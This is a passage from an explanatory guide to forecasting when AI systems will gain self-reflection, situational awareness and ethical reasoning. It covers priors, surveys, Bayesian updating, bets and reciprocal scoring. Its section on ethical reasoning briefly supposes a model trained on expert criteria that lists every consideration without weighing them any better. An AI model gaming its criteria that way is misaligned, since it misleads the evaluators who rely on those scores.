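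This reply works for advice but not for every role. If a hospital let a machine decide who receives an organ, someone would still need to answer for the machine's decisions, however good they were. A lack of feeling could also make a machine worse at noticing what matters to a frightened patient, but that weakness should be visible in its answers. If a forecaster thinks ethical reasoning requires guilt or compassion, no test of advice could settle the forecast.

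### Why a date is so hard to give

The predicted date for AI mastering ethical reasoning depends heavily on which measure a forecaster chooses. If the measure is whether people rate AI's advice as highly as a well-known ethicist's, the date has already passed, because GPT-4o met that standard in Dillion's study. Few people took this to mean that the problem was solved.

If the measure is consistency, progress could be quick. A developer can generate thousands of irrelevant changes to a case, and a computer can check whether the verdict stays the same without anyone deciding which verdict is right. Checkable results like this have helped developers improve models at programming. But a system trained only to keep its verdict would also keep it after a relevant change, such as Mr Hall becoming delirious. Developers would therefore need to include relevant changes too, and people would have to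 choose those.

The quality of a model's reasons is the hardest measure to forecast. Experts have to write the scoring criteria, and *MoReBench* covers only one generation of models, so it doesn't show how scores change over time. A developer could also train a model on such criteria until it listed every consideration an expert might want but was no better at weighing them.

Even a clear change in models' verdicts can be hard to interpret as progress. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that between two versions, ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas moved towards saving the most people. A utilitarian would call that an improvement, while someone who puts individual rights first would say the newer model was worse. Both could expect the trend to continue and still disagree about whether it leads towards ethical reasoning or away from it.

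The specimen claim gives 2036 to 2076 for all of this. A system that treats like cases alike and gives reasons most ethicists accept could plausibly exist before 2036. Researchers have barely begun to measure how far current models are from finding the nurse's note by themselves and changing their advice because of it, so test results give little support to any date for that ability.

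## Making an estimate of one's own and keeping score

A forecaster can estimate the probability of the specimen claim knowing only that researchers have been trying to build thinking machines since the field began in 1956, with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and that they haven't succeeded in 70 years. This estimate is a useful starting point because it doesn't depend on surveys, trends or tests, so the forecaster can add each of these afterwards without counting any of them twice.

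### Starting from ignorance

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the outset that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. For AI, each year is a trial, and success means that the ability arrives. After n failures in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of success in the next year as

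$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is the share of successes we would have seen if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure had come before the real trials. After 70 failures it is 1 in 72, or 1.4 per cent, and it falls slightly with each further failure. Multiplying the chances of failure for the next k years, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success within k years is

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+k+1} = \frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

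With n = 70, the probability is 10/81, or 12 per cent, within ten years and 50/121, or 41 per cent, within fifty. That leaves 29 per cent for "10 to 50 years" and 59 per cent for later.

The result depends heavily on when the forecaster starts counting.

| Counting from | Why someone might choose it | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Industrial revolution | 4% | 18% |
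| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 12% | 41% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 27% | 65% |
| 2024 | Researchers begin to test language models for introspection in earnest | 77% | 94% |

The last row is absurd, because two years of failure give little reason to expect success within ten. The rule gives this answer because it starts from an even chance of success in the first year.

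### A more sceptical start

Tom Davidson examined this problem in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given AI researchers a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely go that well, and the rule is still somewhat too optimistic after 70 years without success.

Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50 per cent with a lower first-trial probability, 1/g, based on how long comparable projects have taken. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. In its simplest version, the chance of success within the next k years, after n failures, is

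$$\frac{k}{g+n+k-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case where g is 2. The table counts from 1956.

| First-trial probability | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 12% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 4% |

Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100 for AGI. Among other comparisons, he looks at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11, which took a median of 75 years. His central value, 1/300, implies that such a project has a 25 per cent chance of success in its first hundred years. He considers all his comparisons fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

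Counting years also doesn't account for how much the effort has grown. If each trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 per cent. If it is a percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI, the estimate rises to 15 per cent, because computing power has grown so fast that a few years contain many trials. Weighing these versions together, he arrived at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18. He calculated that this should fall to 4.6 per cent if there was still no AGI by 2025. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost, and few people would say that any system could do that by then.

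A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong forum guide to the method, calls the method "useless" because no year was clearly the first trial and nobody could give that trial a sensible probability. The objection about probability is easier to answer, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as a median wait of 299 years, which people can debate without imagining any trials. It is harder to justify a starting year, especially for self-reflection, which hardly anyone was trying to build in 1956.

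The formula also shows that past failures barely change a forecast that was very low to begin with. Someone who started with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has lowered it only to 1 in 1,070 after 70 years of failure. A very low forecast therefore has to come from a belief that the problem is extremely hard, because decades of failure aren't enough to justify it.

Continued failure to build AGI should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that it is impossible, and raise it more if the forecaster expected quick success. In one of Davidson's examples, a forecaster starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. After 64 years of failure, that chance rises to only 23 per cent if the first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67 per cent if it was 1/10.

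### Tests already passed and tests never run

Laplace's and Davidson's formulas apply only to an event that hasn't happened. Current systems already meet the weak criterion for self-reflection (being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones), so the probability of meeting it is 100 per cent, however many years of failure came first.

It is easier to go wrong with a test that nobody has run, such as the full middling test, which compares a system with the median adult and with three outside models. The years before language models still count as failures, since no machine of that time could have passed. But 2025 may not count as a failure, because an untested system might have been able to pass. If one already could, the formulas would be estimating the wait for something that has happened unnoticed. Running the test would be much more informative than refining the prior.

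### One curve for each reading

When a claim could mean several things, a forecaster can make a separate estimate for each meaning and weight it by how likely that meaning is. Suppose a newspaper reports that AI will "master self-reflection" and the researcher it quotes can't be reached. Ines, whose curve for the middling criterion appeared earlier, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the researcher meant something like the weak criterion, a 60 per cent chance for the middling one and a 20 per cent chance for the strong one. The strong criterion requires a system to be aware of its own thoughts in the way a person is.

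| Reading | Weight | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middling | 60% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Combined | | 37% | 54% | 72% |

The combined figure for 2046 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 54 per cent. It is the right figure for a bet on whether people will one day say the researcher was right, if the weights describe how they will judge the claim. It is a poor guide to AI because 20 of the 54 points come from something that has already happened, and because no experiment on a machine can change the weights, though asking the researcher what the claim meant could. Ines should therefore publish all three curves as well as the average.

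### Asking for all three abilities

The specimen claim also requires situational awareness and ethical reasoning. If each of the three abilities has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, the chance of all three is 12.5 per cent (0.5³) if they are independent, and 50 per cent if they arrive together or not at all. The chance could be lower than 12.5 per cent if progress on one ability tended to hold back another, but there is little sign of this.

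A forecaster can choose a point between the two by imagining different futures. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research will go well, giving each ability an 80 per cent chance by 2050, or badly, giving each 20 per cent. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall. If the abilities are otherwise independent, the chance of all three is

$$0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3 = 0.26$$

or 26 per cent. New models have often raised scores on many tests at once, which suggests strong dependence. *MoReBench*, on the other hand, found almost no correlation between models' moral reasoning and their mathematics or programming.

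Assuming that requirements are independent can produce very low probabilities. In Davidson's example, a forecaster in 2020 applies Laplace's rule separately to three unmet requirements for AGI. The forecaster gives each a 20 per cent chance of being met by 2036, and so gives less than a 1 per cent chance that all three will be. Davidson points out that the estimate would be the same if researchers had already met 997 other requirements, because a forecaster who assumes independence doesn't treat those successes as evidence about the remaining three.

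For the specimen claim, Ines might use the labelling test for situational awareness, her middling test for self-reflection, and the altered-cases test for ethical reasoning. The first and third rows are illustrative guesses based on the test results so far.

| Event | By 2036 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 85% | 92% |
| Self-reflection | 25% | 75% |
| Ethical reasoning | 40% | 80% |
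| All three, if independent | 9% | 55% |
| All three, if fully dependent | 25% | 75% |

Ines's opinion of AI can stay the same while the probability of the claim changes with what the claim means. If it means that the last of the three abilities will arrive between 2036 and 2076, the probability is 47 per cent with independent abilities and 50 per cent with fully dependent ones. The difference is small because dependence raises the probability of having all three by 2036 and by 2076 by similar amounts. If the claim means that *each* ability will arrive within those forty years, the probability is at most 7 per cent, because situational awareness will probably arrive before 2036. If it means only that machines will have all three by 2076, the probability is between 55 and 75 per cent.

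### Counting each piece of evidence once

A forecaster who adjusts a prior for a survey, a trend and a test result can easily count one fact three times, because the trend is made of test results and the surveyed researchers had already seen the trend. Checking when people answered the survey helps avoid this. In December 2024, researchers in the latest AI Impacts round gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Their answer already partly reflects anything they could have known when they gave it.

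Later evidence counts only to the extent that it would have surprised the researchers. In that month, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 40 minutes by METR's measure. If the researchers expected this length to keep doubling every seven months, they would have expected 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026. The measured figure was 12 hours, a little over two doublings more. Progress was about 15 months ahead of schedule, which would bring the 2042 date forward to about 2041. Given the wide margin of error on the 12 hours, progress could have been anywhere from 6 to 32 months ahead. Someone who thinks the pace has permanently increased should move the date even earlier, but needs more evidence than one high reading.

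Ines can check her curve for self-reflection, which gives about 40 per cent for 2042, in the same way. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson's formula gives 9 per cent for that year. The survey, with her earlier allowance for disruptions, implies at least 40 per cent. She has reasons to move only part of the way from the formula's figure towards the survey's, because a change in the survey's wording moved the date by 17 years and nobody knows how accurate such long-range forecasts are. Weighting the two figures equally gives 24 per cent.

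The remaining step comes from tests. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if it will happen})}{P(\text{evidence if it won't})}$$

A probability of 24 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.32. If Ines thinks the self-prediction results published since December 2024 are twice as likely if a system will pass by 2042 as if none will, the odds become 0.64 and the probability 39 per cent, close to her curve. The factor of two is debatable, because *Me, Myself, and π* found evidence of introspection and Song and colleagues found none. A reader who thinks these results cancel out would stay at 24 per cent.

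A replication deserves less weight than the original result. If a second laboratory runs the same test on the same model, it will probably get the same answer whether or not the test measures introspection. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the odds should hardly change. A different test of a different model would provide stronger evidence.

### Questions that come due sooner

Nobody can score a forecast for 2046 today, but a forecaster can attach questions to it that have answers within a year or two. The useful ones would change the longer forecast. Ines might ask whether, by the end of 2028, some system will beat three rival companies' models by 10 points in a trial version of her self-prediction test. She thinks this is 60 per cent likely if a system is going to pass the full test by 2036, and 20 per cent likely if not. Her chance of a yes is therefore

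$$0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.30$$

or 30 per cent. A yes would triple her odds for 2036 and raise her probability from 25 to 50 per cent. A no would halve the odds and lower it to 14. She should write these figures down now, because it will be tempting in 2029 to decide that the result didn't matter. The Forecasting Research Institute published a method for finding informative questions of this kind in 2024, under the name "conditional trees", with AI risk as its example.

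Questions about benchmark scores are the most convenient short-term ones, but people may draw different conclusions from the same scores. In Epoch AI's analysis of the forecasts for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But Epoch AI describes a crucial disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, over how well benchmarks measure real ability. Testing a disagreement like theirs requires a question on which they expect different outcomes, such as how much unsupervised research a company hands over to AI.

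A bet is a simple way to find such a question. Suppose Ines gives the 2028 result 30 per cent and a colleague gives it 10. If she pays him 20 dollars now and he agrees to pay her 100 if it happens, each expects to gain 10 dollars on average. If they can't find any bet that both would accept, they may not disagree about anything that will happen by 2028. Bets on 2046 work less well. At 4 per cent interest, 100 dollars would more than double by then, so neither person would want to tie up money unless the stake earned interest too. Someone who thinks advanced AI might make money worthless also has little reason to bet on its arrival.

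Ines should also review the forecast on fixed dates, keep every old version and note what changed her mind. Her probability of a success by a given year should fall slightly as time passes without one. For example, if no system has passed by the end of 2031, her estimate for 2046 falls from 50 to 44 per cent. Signs of progress should raise it, but if she can predict that next year's review will raise it, she should raise it now.

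### Questions that may never resolve

The strong criterion for self-reflection may never have an agreed answer, so neither scores nor bets can reward accurate forecasts about it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks everyone to predict the other team's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. If each forecaster expects the other team to estimate honestly and carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

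The expectation of honesty matters a great deal. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about winning the prize, with weight π. Her best answer is then

$$f = \frac{\alpha \times \text{her estimate of the truth} + \pi \times \text{her guess at the others' answer}}{\alpha + \pi}$$

Suppose Ines thinks the strong criterion has a 20 per cent chance of being met by 2046 but expects the other team to say 40. If she cares equally about truth and the prize, she will answer 30. The two teams could also save themselves work by settling on an obvious number, such as zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy is no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work, provided that people who do the work expect to reach the same answer.

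Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent.

They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of that month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win money for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes were awarded by lottery. The table gives each group's median error relative to the control group's average, measured in standard deviations, so lower is better.

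| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two paid groups did equally well on central forecasts. When people also had to give high and low estimates, those paid for accuracy did slightly better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03). Both paid groups did clearly better than the lottery group.

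This is encouraging for questions that come due within a month, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that matching such a panel is closer to a different method, in which an expert forecast stands in for the outcome, than to two teams predicting each other. It calls the results very promising but leaves open whether the method works as well outside this set-up. Karger and colleagues did use two teams, each of a dozen strong forecasters, to estimate how various policies would affect Covid deaths in the United States. Nobody can observe deaths under a policy that a government didn't adopt, so they couldn't measure the accuracy of those estimates directly.

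For machine experience, the main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that a whole field can share a mistake. If most experts wrongly believe that only living things can be conscious, the method will reward them for agreeing and give anyone who recognizes the mistake a reason to keep quiet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it for questions about human survival, and argue that it would be worthwhile even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

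### Does a good short-term record carry over?

There is little evidence that giving more weight to people who have been right before improves forecasts for distant dates. In Epoch AI's analysis, people with long and short timelines did about equally well on the questions for 2025. The evidence also accumulates slowly. Only 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known outcomes three years later.

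Caviola and Saad tried another check that didn't require waiting. They asked their 67 participants to predict the median answer that others in their own field would give when asked how likely digital minds are by 2040, and based part of the payment on accuracy. Philosophers and other academics were nearly right, predicting 33 per cent on average when the actual median was 35. Specialists in AI research and policy predicted 32 per cent when the actual median was 50, and the seven professional forecasters predicted 30 per cent when it was 15.

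Caviola and Saad compared people's accuracy on this and a similar question with their other survey answers, including their timelines. Of about 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance. None remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. So people who understood their peers well didn't hold clearly different views about digital minds. But with 67 participants, only a correlation of about 0.4 or more would have remained significant after the correction, so the survey could have missed a modest link. Knowing what colleagues think is also a different skill from knowing when something will happen.

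The results also give a reason for caution about reciprocal scoring. If an organiser had paid the AI specialists only for matching one another, many might have answered about 32 per cent while believing 50. The published forecast would then have reflected their mistaken beliefs about one another's views.

### A checklist for one forecast

1. Write the event as a test with a pass mark, a deadline and someone to judge it. If the claim has several plausible meanings, write a test for each.
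2. Find out whether a system has already passed, or whether nobody has run the test.
3. Look up the exact question that the quoted experts answered, and the month in which they answered it.
4. Work out a starting figure with k/(g + n + k − 1). Try 2, 100 and 300 for g, and at least two starting years.
5. Decide how much probability to put on "never" before filling in any dates.
6. Move part of the way towards the best survey. After that, count only evidence that would have surprised the people who answered it.
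7. For each new result, compare how likely it would be if the event were coming with how likely it would be if it weren't.
8. If the claim joins several abilities, multiply their probabilities for a low figure and take the smallest one for a high figure.
9. Write down a probability for at least three dates, and check that it never falls from one date to the next.
10. Add a few questions that come due within two years, and write what the long-range figure will become after each possible answer.
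11. Offer someone who disagrees a bet on one of those questions.
12. Date the forecast, keep the old versions and choose the day of the next review.
13. Work out a Brier score for whatever has come due, but don't treat it as proof of skill until there are dozens of fairly independent questions.
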